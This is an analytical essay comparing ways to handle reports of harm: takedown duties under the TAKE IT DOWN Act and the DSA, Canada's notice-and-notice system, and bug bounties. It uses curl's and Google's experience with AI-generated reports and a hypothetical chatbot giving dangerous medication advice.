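Copyright law often fails people whose intimate pictures appear online without their consent. The Copyright Office advises that someone who took their own picture can probably send a takedown notice, but someone who only appears in it usually can't, because the photographer owns the copyright. Under the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the person depicted can demand removal no matter who took the picture. The Act also covers realistic fakes, including those made with AI.

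A platform that mainly hosts its users' content must offer a way to request removal. A request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. This moves part of the cost of finding harm from the victim to the company. In its guidance, the FTC asks platforms to accept requests from people without accounts and to give every request a tracking number, and it warns of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

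Unlike section 512, the Act imposes a direct duty. A platform that ignores a valid request breaks the law, whether or not anyone could have sued it over the image. The FTC (2026) began enforcing the rule on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints about platforms. The week before, its chairman had written to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. According to Newsroom America, the agency then sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In its template letter for "nudify" services, which digitally undress people in photographs, the agency objected that they offered no way to request removal, but noted that the letter was not a formal finding of a violation. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked victims to report platforms that missed the deadline. The letters and complaints show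 that the agency is paying attention, but not how many images platforms removed on time.

Reed Smith's *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down* argues that a single complaint is enough to establish a violation of the Take It Down Act if it shows a valid request and an image still online. That may be slightly overstated, since the Act penalises a failure to "reasonably comply". But platforms will still find it safest to remove whatever people report, because the Act protects good-faith removal where the circumstances make unlawful publication apparent and has no similar protection for honest but mistaken refusals.

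The Act has no sanction for false requests. The person asking does not swear to anything, the platform need not tell the user who posted the image, and the user has no counter-notice procedure. Someone could impersonate an adult performer and report videos the performer made and posted consensually. The Act requires no identity check before the platform removes them and gives the performer no procedure for getting them back, so she would depend on whatever appeal the platform offered.

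There are good reasons not to copy section 512's counter-notice. If the person who posted an intimate image objected, the victim would have to sue within about two weeks or see the image return. Leaving an abusive image online is also usually much worse than wrongly removing a lawful one. Neither reason explains why Congress left out a penalty for people who knowingly lie. That penalty would not have delayed any removal, although it might have frightened some victims who were unsure of their rights.

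### The European version

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers all illegal content, from counterfeit goods to threats. Article 16 requires hosts to accept electronic notices from anyone through a system that is easy to find and use, and it sets no fee. A notice must explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location and state the reporter's good-faith belief that the notice is accurate and complete. Reporters normally give a name and email address, but they don't have to when reporting child sexual abuse.

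The host has to confirm receipt, decide carefully and not arbitrarily, and tell the reporter what it decided and how to challenge it. It does not have to remove everything people report. A notice gives the host legal knowledge of illegal content, and so puts its liability shield at risk, only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A host that leaves up a debatable post after a vague notice is therefore in a safer position than one that ignores a proper American copyright notice. A host that removes a post must normally give its reasons to the user who posted it, and users of larger platforms then have at least six months to complain to the platform for free.

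Under Article 23, if someone frequently files "manifestly unfounded" notices, a platform must warn them and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. It must consider how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of their total these made up, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. Small companies are exempt.

This penalty takes away access rather than money, and it treats honest reporters better than a filing fee does. The parent could make several sincere mistakes without losing the right to report, while someone who sent thousands of careless notices would eventually lose it. But Article 23 does little to stop a rival who needs only one false complaint to succeed, or someone who returns with a new email address.

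| | Section 512 | Take It Down Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can file | Copyright owner or agent | Person depicted or their representative | Anyone |
| Time limit | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours | No fixed number of hours |
| Pressure on the company | Loss of its liability shield | Civil penalties | Loss of its liability shield, and fines |
| Remedy for the accused | Counter-notice | None | Reasons for the decision and, on larger platforms, a free complaint |
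| Sanction for false reports | Damages, if the sender knew | None | Suspension, if frequent and manifestly unfounded |

### How Cox v. Sony weakened the threat

Section 512 encourages companies to act by protecting them from lawsuits, so they have less reason to act when the lawsuits are less dangerous. The US Supreme Court made them less dangerous in March 2026, when it ruled in a case that Sony and other music companies had brought against Cox Communications, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers whom copyright owners had repeatedly accused of piracy. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), Cox had received more than 163,000 notices and cut off only a handful of subscribers. Before the ruling, Cox had lost its liability shield because it lacked a reasonable policy on repeat infringers, and a jury had awarded the music companies $1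 billion.

All nine justices voted to overturn that verdict. The majority held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended the infringement. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement and continuing to provide the service is not enough.

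Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected to such a narrow rule. She argued that internet providers no longer face a realistic prospect of this kind of liability and so have little reason to follow section 512. The majority answered that the section provides a defence and was not meant to create liability.

The earlier example shows how much could change if the same rule protected hosts. If the chance of a $30,000 judgment fell from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the expected cost of ignoring a valid notice would drop from $300 to $3, and the host would remove the video only if the notice was more than two-thirds likely to be valid. If the chance fell to zero, the host would have no financial reason to remove anything. In this example, the host goes from removing nearly everything to ignoring many valid notices, and examining them isn't worth the money at either extreme.

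It is unsettled whether Cox protects hosts to that extent. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) defend the decision for companies that only carry data, but accept that it creates uncertainty for hosts such as YouTube. Mass Law Blog takes the bleaker view that providers can now ignore notices as long as they don't encourage infringement or design a service for it. Suzanne Hengl, a copyright lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, thinks ignoring notices is still risky.

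An early ruling supports Hengl. A photography company alleged that Twitter, now X, had done nothing about more than 100 notices, and a federal court in California let its claims proceed. The judge noted that Cox had at least tried to discourage piracy. The court was deciding whether the case could continue, so it had to assume that the allegations were true. Copyright owners can also still sue a company that profits directly from infringement it has the power to stop, though that claim failed against Cox because its subscribers paid a flat fee.

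A careful host will probably keep answering notices for now, but an internet provider has much less reason to. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, told senators that the ruling had "definitely altered the incentives" and suggested that Congress might respond, according to Legis1. The Take It Down Act does not have this weakness, because its penalties do not depend on whether a victim could sue the platform.

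### Taking down a behaviour

A host can find and delete a file, but the parent is complaining about something a chatbot tends to do. Deleting the conversation would remove the evidence and leave the chatbot just as likely to give another teenager the same advice.

Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt describes how people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make images of real people, including children, in bathing suits. Under the Take It Down Act, a victim can have a qualifying image and its identical copies removed, but another user can then make a slightly different one, and the victim has to file again. Minnesota has tried to ban the "nudification" technology itself, and xAI has sued to block the law. Masnick has no sympathy for such tools, but he thinks the ban is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional.

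A company that wanted to "take down" the medication advice would have three main options:

- It could add a filter that blocks answers about stopping prescribed drugs. This is quick, but a differently worded question might get past it.
- It could retrain the model to answer better. That takes longer and can change other answers too.
- It could withdraw the model or the feature, which would stop the advice but also take the service away from everyone who uses it safely.

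It is also hard to tell whether the company has succeeded. The FTC can open a web page to see whether an image is still there, but if a chatbot gives the dangerous advice in 2% of its replies, a person who asks 50 times still has a 36% chance of never seeing it. To be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 replies in a row without the bad advice. A 48-hour deadline might be long enough to install a filter, but probably not to retrain a model and test it properly.

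Section 512's bargain also fits this case badly because it shields companies from liability for material that their users store, whereas the chatbot's maker produced the advice with its own system. The maker both receives the report and is accused in it, so there is no outside user to send a counter-notice. People who lose good answers to an overcautious filter might object, but nobody would notify them.

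The duties in Article 16 would be easier to adapt to chatbots than a duty to remove. A law could require the company to acknowledge the parent's report, investigate it, and explain by a deadline what it found and what it changed, if anything. If the parent had mistaken a story for advice, the company would explain that and leave the chatbot as it was. Each report would cost the company more than a takedown costs a host, because the company would have to check whether the complaint was right.

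## The case for passing the complaint on

A company that checks every complaint has to pay for the checking and may still get the answer wrong. Suppose a film studio tells an internet provider that someone has shared a film over one of its connections. The provider can work out which customer had the connection, but not who in the household was using it or whether the studio's software made a mistake. Supporters of notice-and-notice think the provider should just forward the complaint to that customer, which only the provider can do. The customer can then stop sharing, explain or do nothing, and the studio has to go to court if it wants to take the matter further.

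Passing complaints on saves the provider most of the cost of sorting them. If an employee earning $35 an hour spent two minutes on each of a million notices, the wages would total about $1.2 million, and many of the decisions would be guesses. It also protects the accused. In *Rogers Communications Inc. v. Voltage Pictures, LLC* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada explained that Parliament preferred this system to American notice-and-takedown, which critics had accused of undermining the presumption of innocence and restricting free expression. The Canadian system covers hosts as well as internet providers. According to the Canadian Bar Association essay, a Canadian storage service is not liable for its users' infringing files unless it learns of the infringement through a court decision. The host in the earlier example removed a $2 video even though the notice was almost certainly wrong.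 In Canada, the risk of liability would not have given it a reason to do so.

### What the law requires

Under section 41.25 of Canada's *Copyright Act* (1985), a notice must give the claimant's name and address, identify the work and the claimant's interest in it, and describe the infringement, including when and where it happened. For file sharing, the location is an internet protocol (IP) address, the number that identifies a connection. The time matters because most IP addresses pass from one customer to another. The Act does not require the claimant to swear to anything.

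Under section 41.26 of the Act, the provider must forward the notice electronically "as soon as feasible" and tell the claimant that it has done so, or why it could not. It must keep the records that could identify the customer for six months, or for a year if the claimant sues and tells the provider in time. The claimant does not learn the customer's name at this stage. Neither section requires the provider to cut off customers who receive many notices.

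A provider that fails in these duties owes the claimant between $5,000 and $10,000 (all sums in this part are Canadian dollars), and the claimant has no other remedy against it. Forwarding a notice takes only an email, and the section sets no penalty for forwarding a false one, so the safest policy for a provider is to forward every notice that has the right form.

The responsible minister can set a maximum fee for this work, but until one is set, providers may not charge. No minister had set one by August 2019, when the Federal Court noted in *Voltage Pictures, LLC v. Salna* (2019) that forwarding was still free. In *Voltage Pictures, LLC v. John Doe* (2017), the Federal Court of Appeal gave reasons for thinking this fair. Providers had six months' warning to automate their systems, and they could pass the remaining cost on to subscribers, "some of whom are the suspected infringers". Other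 subscribers pay too, though probably very little each.

### Who pays to learn a name

The 2018 Supreme Court case was about the cost of the next step. Voltage Pictures and several other film companies wanted to sue about 55,000 people for sharing their films. They planned a "reverse class action", in which a claimant sues a whole group through one representative. They began with a single customer of Rogers, a large internet provider.

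They needed a Norwich order to learn the customer's name. This is a court order that makes a third party disclose information about a suspected wrongdoer. The claimant must have a genuine claim and no other practical way to get the information, and the public interest in disclosure must outweigh the customer's privacy. The claimant must also pay the provider's reasonable costs. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018), one purpose of this payment was to keep requests from overwhelming providers. Filing fees are usually justified for the same reason.

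Rogers asked for $100 an hour plus tax, and said identifying a customer took 20 to 30 minutes. MobileSyrup (2018), a Canadian technology news site, put the bill for 55,000 people at $2.75 million, or $50 each. Voltage argued that the Copyright Act already required Rogers to do the work for free.

The Federal Court sided with Rogers in 2016, but the Federal Court of Appeal reversed the decision and awarded Rogers nothing. It reasoned that Rogers had already identified the customer when it forwarded the notice, and was now charging to repeat the work on a different computer system. The only evidence of the actual cost was a 2012 figure of "at most" $0.50 per IP address, which the judges considered too imprecise to use.

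The Supreme Court held that Rogers had to bear the cost of identifying which customer had the IP address and of making sure its records were accurate, because the notice system already required both. Rogers could charge for using those records to find a name and postal address, which the notice system did not require. Justice Suzanne Côté agreed that Rogers should be paid but would have let it charge for every step. She pointed out that customers' details change, so a provider that skips the final checks could expose the wrong person to a lawsuit.

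The case then went back to the Federal Court to set the amount. Rogers wanted $100 for looking up one customer at five points in time, while Voltage said the work was worth $3.50 to $5. In 2019 the judge awarded $67.23 plus tax. He allowed $35 an hour for wages and nothing for benefits, training, buildings or computers, although Rogers had put its full cost, excluding lawyers, at $71.10 an hour. Voltage asked the Federal Court of Appeal to review even this sum, according to The Wire Report's *Disclosure cost to Rogers based on ‘irrelevant’ evidence* (2019).

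The award seems to contain an arithmetic error. Rogers had timed 20 look-ups, and matching modems to customers took 97 minutes in total, or 4.85 minutes each. The judge used 4.85 minutes in one part of the ruling but 19.4 minutes in the final calculation. The billable work therefore came to about 23 minutes per look-up, although the entire process, including the parts Rogers had to do for free, had taken about 12. With the 4.85-minute figure, Rogers would have received about $25.

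The size of the slip matters when a claimant wants thousands of names. A typical customer needs two look-ups, so the possible prices are:

| Basis for the price | Per person | For 55,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit in the 2012 evidence | $0.50 | $27,500 |
| 2019 ruling, with 4.85 minutes for matching | about $10 | about $545,000 |
| Estimate by the copyright lawyer's blog Excess Copyright | $14 | $770,000 |
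| 2019 ruling, as the judge calculated it | about $27 | about $1.5 million |
| Rogers' request, by MobileSyrup's estimate | $50 | $2.75 million |

Excess Copyright's *Canadian Copyright Mass Litigation* (2019) calculated its figure by applying the $35 rate to the 12-minute average. Other providers could charge more than Rogers. Bell charged $50 per IP address, and Videotron charged $200 per address for up to five.

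Under this system, complaining is free, but learning the accused person's name costs money and requires a judge's approval. This is better than a fee on every notice because a claimant pays only when about to do something that could seriously hurt the accused. Caron, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, suggested that the cost might encourage copyright owners to choose their targets more carefully instead of suing in bulk. That depends on the price, since $0.50 a name would hardly matter, while $50 might lead a small photographer with a good claim to give up along with the speculators.

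### Settlement demands

The free first step had a weakness because the original law listed what a notice had to contain but not what it could not contain. A claimant could add a demand for money, and the provider had to deliver it at its own expense to someone whose name the claimant did not know. The 86-year-old woman accused of downloading a zombie game received such a demand.

The claimant did not need a strong case, because people paid out of fear or to make the matter go away. Suppose a company sent 10,000 notices demanding $300 each, and one recipient in 100 paid. It would collect $30,000 and spend almost nothing. If it first had to buy the names at $14 each, it would spend $140,000 and lose money.

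The minister could have allowed a forwarding fee of more than $3, which would also have made the scheme unprofitable. But honest copyright owners would have had to pay it too. Parliament instead changed what a notice could contain. Since 13 December 2018, according to the Government of Canada's record of the *Copyright Act*, a notice may not include an offer to settle, a request for payment or personal information, or a link to such an offer or request. Providers have no duty to forward notices that break this rule.

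A year before the ban, the Federal Court of Appeal had listed the chance to offer the copyright owner an apology or a settlement among the benefits of receiving a notice. Recipients can still make such an offer, but the claimant can no longer ask for one through the provider.

However, enforcement is weak. The ban has no penalty of its own for claimants who break it, so the provider has to spot the demand. A provider risks at least $5,000 for wrongly blocking a proper notice but nothing under these sections for letting a demand through. The ban also covers only the notice. A claimant with a Norwich order can still write to the customer and ask for money, but by then the claimant has paid for the customer's name and satisfied a judge that the claim is genuine.

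### Volumes and effects

Notices are plentiful. Justice Côté wrote of the "millions" that Rogers' automated platform generated. During consultations on the law, telecommunications companies said they had forwarded millions at their own expense before the law existed.

Whether the notices reduce infringement is much harder to establish. Sections 41.25 and 41.26 do not require anyone to count notices or publish results. A copyright owner cannot easily tell whether a recipient stopped, because the same person may appear under a new IP address. The provider could see whether a customer received a second notice, but a customer who didn't may have either stopped or found a way to hide. The Supreme Court quoted a Rogers representative who told Parliament that the system was "not a silver bullet" but a first step towards legal action.

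The notices may still help when the recipient is innocent. The Supreme Court gave the example of a parent or employer who gets a notice about somebody else's use of their connection and can find out who was responsible. An internet provider would have no way to do that.

### What a false notice can still do

A rival firm has much less to gain from a false complaint if the complaint can't get material removed. In the earlier example, a false complaint was worth about $250 to the rival, but if the complaint were only passed on to the competitor, the rival would gain little beyond wasting someone's time.

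Ordinary recipients are easier to hurt. Many will not know that a notice proves nothing, even though the Supreme Court said so in 2018 and the Federal Court of Appeal later refused to hold a subscriber liable just for being linked to an IP address. A notice can also reach the wrong person, because customers mistype their email addresses and some people clone other customers' modems to hide their identity or steal internet service. Each notice, true or false, also makes the provider keep records that could identify somebody.

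Worried customers also cost the provider money. In a case that began before the current law, TekSavvy, another internet provider, billed Voltage more than $300,000 after a disclosure order. According to the law firm Blakes, the bill included the cost of responding to customers TekSavvy had notified. The court refused to make Voltage pay for notices it found unnecessary.

AI makes false claims easier to produce. The Canadian Bar Association essay describes a copyright threat from a law firm that somebody had invented with AI. A forwarding system would deliver such a threat if it had the right form, and nobody along the way would have to read it.

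When a complaint is true, the material still stays up, the accused can ignore the notice, and the claimant must pay to go further. That may be tolerable for a film studio that has lost a few sales. It would be terrible for the victim of an intimate image posted without consent, particularly because the notice sent to the accused contains the claimant's name and address.

### Forwarding complaints about a chatbot

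Many businesses build chatbots on another company's models. Suppose the teenager's chatbot belongs to a small tutoring company and runs on a large developer's model. The parent recognises only the developer's name and complains to it. Under a rule like Canada's, the developer would match the complaint to the tutoring company's account, forward it, tell the parent it had done so and keep a record. It would face a fixed penalty for failing to do this, but would not have to decide whether the parent was right.

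The tutoring company is well placed to handle the complaint because it wrote the chatbot's instructions and can change them the same day. It also knows whether it offers a storytelling feature that might explain the conversation. If developers instead had to cut off any customer accused of causing harm, a rival might get the chatbot shut down with one false complaint.

But the developer must be able to find the business. In Canada, an IP address and a time are enough, because the internet provider assigned the address. The parent has only a screenshot and the chatbot's name, which may not match any name in the developer's records. The tutoring company could fix this by displaying a reference number in each conversation. If the company had downloaded a freely available model and run it on its own computers, the developer would have no account to look up, so it could not pass the complaint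 on.

Forwarding also fails when the model is at fault. The tutoring company can add an instruction about medication, but it cannot retrain the model. Suppose 200 businesses use the model and each receives one complaint about the same dangerous advice. Each might reasonably treat it as a fluke, while a developer that read the complaints before forwarding them would see a pattern. A developer whose only duty is to forward complaints does not have to read them, and it might prefer not to know about the problem.

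If the parent's complaint is about ChatGPT, OpenAI is both the developer and the business that runs the chatbot, so it could forward the complaint only to the teenager who was using it.

The Canadian system also relies on courts to settle disputes that a notice doesn't resolve. A copyright owner can sue to enforce a legal right, but the parent in this example probably has nothing to sue over, because the teenager did not follow the advice. If the tutoring company ignored the complaint, the parent would have no second step, and the chatbot could keep giving other teenagers the same advice.

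## The case for paying the reporter

Filing fees, takedown duties and forwarding duties deal with reports that somebody already wants to make. None of them pays anyone to look for a flaw before it hurts people. Supporters of bug bounties argue that outsiders search too little without pay. A true report benefits everyone who uses the product, but the reporter bears the whole cost of the search and gets little of the benefit. Since the owner gains from the repair, supporters say, the owner should pay for the search.

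Suppose a tester could spend 40 hours, worth $2,000, looking for dangerous medication advice in a chatbot, with a 20% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise do $100,000 of harm. The search is worth $20,000 on average to the public but almost nothing to the tester, who won't do it unpaid. A reward above $10,000 makes the search worthwhile for the tester, because a 20% chance of $10,000 is worth $2,000. Hiring testers would cost the company about the same, since it would pay for an average of five searches to find one flaw. With a bounty, the testers carry the risk of finding nothing, and the company hears from people it would never have hired.

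The argument depends on the company losing something when its users are harmed. If it expects to bear only $5,000 of the $100,000, through lawsuits or lost customers, a $10,000 reward would cost it more than it saves, and the flaw stays in the product. Companies decide what their bounties cover, and they have the most reason to cover flaws that would hurt them too.

*Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, by the security company Sophos, describes how the company's bug bounty programme has worked since 2017. Sophos reasons that its own staff will never catch everything, and that outsiders test its products all year while an audit covers only one moment. About 420 people took part in 2025, and the company paid $59,400 for a little over 50 reports. That averages about $141 per participant, though most must have earned nothing.

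Bounties can benefit users quickly. In May 2020, researchers at Code White, a German security company, were trying to build an attack on Sophos's firewall for staged break-ins. They found a different flaw that could have let an outsider run code on the device, and reported it through the bounty late one evening. Sophos reproduced it and began sending out a fix the next day.

### How a bounty works

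The owner first publishes a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. Google's bounty for its open-source software, code that anyone may read and reuse, covers projects such as the Go programming language, along with the settings of the repositories that store them. Rewards range from $100 to $31,337, depending on the flaw's severity and the project's importance (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Separate bounties cover flaws closely tied to Google's cloud or AI products. In 2025, Sophos offered up to $80,000 for the worst kind of flaw in its main Windows product and up to $5,000 for flaws in products without a category of their own.

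Bounty rules have also usually asked testers to stop as soon as they have some evidence of a flaw, so that they don't access customers' data. Sophos now doubts that this requires enough proof. Its engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce one vivid report before finding that the sender had made it up. The company suggests giving trusted researchers a controlled way to go further and show real damage. GitHub already expects a working demonstration with each report and refers researchers to a list of findings that do not qualify.

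The owner grades the reported flaw, and the grade determines the payment. In GitHub's invitation-only tier, a medium flaw earns $7,500 and a high one $20,000. Stenberg (2024) explained in *curl bug-bounty stats* that the curl team sometimes chose a grade against the researcher's wishes. A bounty is an unusual market because the buyer sees the goods before setting the price. Sophos runs its bounty through an outside platform partly because it expects arguments over severity and scope.

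Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, because otherwise a finder could share it with friends and have each of them claim the reward. But this rule also denies payment to others who found the flaw independently. If ten people each put $200 worth of effort into finding a bug with a $1,000 reward, their combined effort is worth twice what the owner pays.

A report can also be correct and earn nothing. After six years of curl's bounty, Stenberg counted 520 reports, of which 78 described real vulnerabilities and another 104 described bugs that were not vulnerabilities. The team could fix those bugs, but the bounty rewarded only vulnerabilities.

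The two can be hard to tell apart. One reporter found that curl could wrongly accept a website's security certificate if the address began with a dot, which no normal web address does. The team fixed the bug in December 2025 but thought almost no user would encounter it, so it refused to list the bug in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes, and lost in June 2026. A company could treat the parent's report the same way, by correcting the medication advice and ruling that bad advice falls outside its bounty.

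Money can also attract dishonest sellers. In 2022 Sophos paid $20,000 to a researcher who reported a serious firewall flaw under a pseudonym. It later found that attackers had exploited the flaw before the report. The researcher claimed to be in Japan, but their device appeared to be in China. Sophos does not have enough evidence to link the researcher to the attacks, but it worries that somebody may have used the flaw before selling it.

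### Curl with and without a reward

Curl opened its bug bounty in April 2019, with rewards funded by a separate project, the Internet Bug Bounty. The rewards totaled more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities, an average of about $1,150 each. For years, a little over 15% of the reports were valid. At a cost of $150 to $1,200 to check each report, the team did roughly $1,000 to $8,000 worth of checking for each vulnerability it confirmed. When the valid rate fell below 5% in 2025, that rose to at least $3,000 to $24,000, so even the low estimate was more than twice the average reward.

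Most reports were already wrong before the flood. In October 2024 Stenberg found that 65.3% of them did not describe a bug at all. This did not surprise him, because he thought the offer of money attracts "luck-seekers". By July 2025 curl was receiving about two reports a week, and Stenberg counted about 20% of them as obvious AI junk. Removing that junk would have raised the share of valid reports only from 5% to about 6%, so it cannot account for the whole decline in that share. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many people whose reports looked human.

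HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes that paid rewards, including Ruby, Node.js and Rails. The other programmes' report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly over the four quarters in which curl's rose sharply. Their reporters could use the same AI tools, so the combination of rewards and AI did not cause a surge in reports everywhere. Stenberg still believed that the money was a large part of curl's problem, though he could not say why curl suffered more than the rest.

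Curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026 and moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. Reports fell, but Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week* on 12 February that some AI junk had already reached the new inbox. Later that month he said the inflow had dropped substantially, but he could not tell whether people had lost interest because the money was gone or had not found the new address.

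The team disliked GitHub's system, which could not publish rejected reports or label them, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the reward. Report numbers then climbed. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that they were running at about double the 2025 rate, that junk was no longer a problem, and that almost every report showed signs of AI use.

| Period | Reward | Platform | Number of reports | Valid rate |
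|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% in most years |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Down substantially | Too few reports to tell |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double 2025 | 15% to 16% |

The higher valid rate did not reduce the number of invalid reports. Of every 100 reports in 2025, about 5 were valid and 95 were not. At twice the volume and a valid rate of 15.5%, 31 of 200 are valid and 169 are not. Many of the 169 are still useful. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg puts the share of 2026 reports that describe an ordinary bug at about 43%, which would be 86 of the 200. The remaining 83 or so describe no bug.

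By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as in the nearly seven years it paid for them. Some came from AI scans the project had agreed to, not from unpaid strangers, but ending the bounty clearly did not leave curl short of reports.

Curl's exhausted team refused all vulnerability reports during July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, describes almost immediate relief among his colleagues, who went back to writing features. Customers with paid support contracts still got full service, but no other company bought a contract to get it. On 26 October curl began asking people to report less serious flaws in its public issue tracker. Stenberg, in *Scrutinize our assessments*, accepts that attackers will see those flaws sooner, but hopes more people will help assess and fix them.

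### Separating the reward from the tools

People often conflate two explanations for the flood of reports, that bounties encourage people to gamble on a payout and that AI has made reports almost effortless to write. Curl's experience helps to separate them because curl stopped offering a reward while AI still made reports easy to write.

Reports doubled after the reward ended, so the reward was not necessary for a flood of them. An unpaid reporter may still gain something from a confirmed flaw, such as public credit, an entry in the CVE catalogue or publicity for a new scanning tool. If that gain is worth $20 and AI has cut the effort to $1, a 5% chance of success is enough to justify filing. The same person would not have filed when it took $50 of effort.

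The fact that reports had become easy to write did not make junk inevitable either. Reports took no more effort to write in April 2026 than in 2025, yet the valid rate had tripled. When a reader asked Stenberg what he had changed, he replied from his bagder account that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". On this view, AI tools in 2025 were good at writing reports but poor at finding flaws, and by March 2026 they had become good at both.

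That is probably the main reason for the improvement, but curl cannot prove it. The better models and tools that Lee describes came out in February 2026, within weeks of the last reward. People who had been pasting AI output into the form for money may have left when the rewards ended. To separate the two effects, curl would have had to keep paying through the spring, or stop paying a year earlier, when the tools were worse.

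Evidence from other projects is mixed. In a quick poll he called unscientific, Stenberg heard of the same trend from more than two dozen projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, still offers rewards, which suggests that reports can improve without ending payment. Google also still offered rewards through its open-source bounty, but in October 2026 it was complaining that most submissions were invalid. Both were paying when the better tools were available, but they may have differed in how much proof they demanded, since Mozilla insists on a reproducible test case.

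The evidence therefore suggests that better tools are the main cause of the volume of reports. The reward affects the quality of reports most when a receiver reads claims without first seeing proof, because a speculator then has a chance at the reward with almost no effort.

### Why Google paused and HackerOne's rate held steady

Google paused product reports in its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026 after a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to a statement quoted in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google had already complained in March about imaginary bugs and trivial issues, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). The problem that exhausted curl's small, partly voluntary team also affected Google, one of the richest companies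 in the world, which preferred to close the channel rather than sort the submissions.

The pause is narrow, however. Google still accepts reports about its open-source supply chain (the systems that build and deliver the code) and is processing every report that arrived before October. It has directed researchers to its other bounties and to a programme that pays for security improvements instead of reports. It plans to give an update in the first quarter of 2027. Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026).

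Google's "vast majority" is also hard to compare with other programmes' figures. Sophos has paid for 1,343 of 7,091 submissions since it opened its public bounty, so about 81% earned nothing, yet it regards the programme as a success. Google's phrase could describe a rate not much worse than Sophos's, or one as bad as curl's in 2025.

HackerOne's figures look much better. In April 2026 it announced that submissions on its platform had grown by 76% in a year and reached a record in March. It had confirmed about 25% of findings as exploitable, a share that held steady during the surge. The proportion of vulnerabilities it classed as critical or high severity rose to 32%, from its usual range of 26–28%.

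Receivers have more work even when the share of submissions that hold up stays the same. For every 100 submissions a year earlier, there are now 176. At a steady 25%, the number that hold up rises from 25 to 44, and the number that do not rises from 75 to 132. Receivers therefore have 19 more real flaws to repair and 57 more claims to read and reject.

The gap between HackerOne's 25% and curl's 5% in 2025 has several likely causes. HackerOne's figure is an average across its platform, so it can hold steady while a few public programmes become unworkable. The average also includes private programmes, which only invited researchers can join and which the surge affected less than public ones. Lee writes that programmes covering open-source code had even higher submission rates, partly because of duplicates.

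Receivers also define a valid report differently. In November 2026 Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one batch. The curl team confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities, or 11%, but another 36 were ordinary bugs, so 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem. The team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability, which lowers the valid rate even if the reports are just as good. HackerOne counts exploitable findings, which is not necessarily the test that curl or Sophos applies.

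HackerOne also has a commercial interest in the numbers. It makes money from bounties, and the April announcement launched a paid service for checking reports. A large rise in submissions helps sell that service, and a steady share of real flaws reassures customers that bounties still work. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but independent counts from individual programmes, like the ones Stenberg publishes, deserve more weight.

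### What a reward buys now

As searching becomes cheaper, owners should be able to pay less for it, and they have begun to. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that payments to researchers rose by 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). If submissions grew by 76% over the same period, the average payment per submission fell by more than a quarter. Sprague expects routine findings to earn less because owners can find those bugs with automated tools.

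She thinks people still have an advantage in finding flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that a customer could abuse. Models trained on similar data may also miss the same flaws in a target, so paying a varied crowd can still uncover new ones. In HackerOne's survey of 408 researchers, 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher rewards.

An owner that can run the tools itself has less reason to pay outsiders to run them. This is especially true if its code is private, because its staff can scan the source while outsiders can only test the finished product. Searching in-house also avoids duplicate and speculative reports. The owner can then focus its bounties on flaws its own search missed and pay more for those that are hard to find.

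Rewards also do less good when the owner cannot keep up with repairs. HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in payments between July 2025 and June 2026, or about $970 per report. The number of valid reports still waiting for a fix rose by 131% from 2024 to 2026, even though the average time to fix one fell from 135 days to 62. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, stopped taking new reports in 2026. SecurityWeek attributes the pause to a surge in AI-assisted research and describes a wider imbalance between reports and the capacity to deal with them. An owner with such a backlog would do better to spend additional money on engineers than on rewards.

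Supporters of bounties can reply that the flaws exist whether or not anyone reports them, and that attackers have the same tools. An owner with a long list of known flaws can at least repair the worst ones first. This is a strong reason to look for serious flaws, but a weak reason to pay for another hundred trivial ones. Even curl, which almost never receives a report of a serious flaw, learned in September 2026 of one that could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Anthropic's scanning service had found it, and curl shortened its release schedule by two weeks to deliver the fix.

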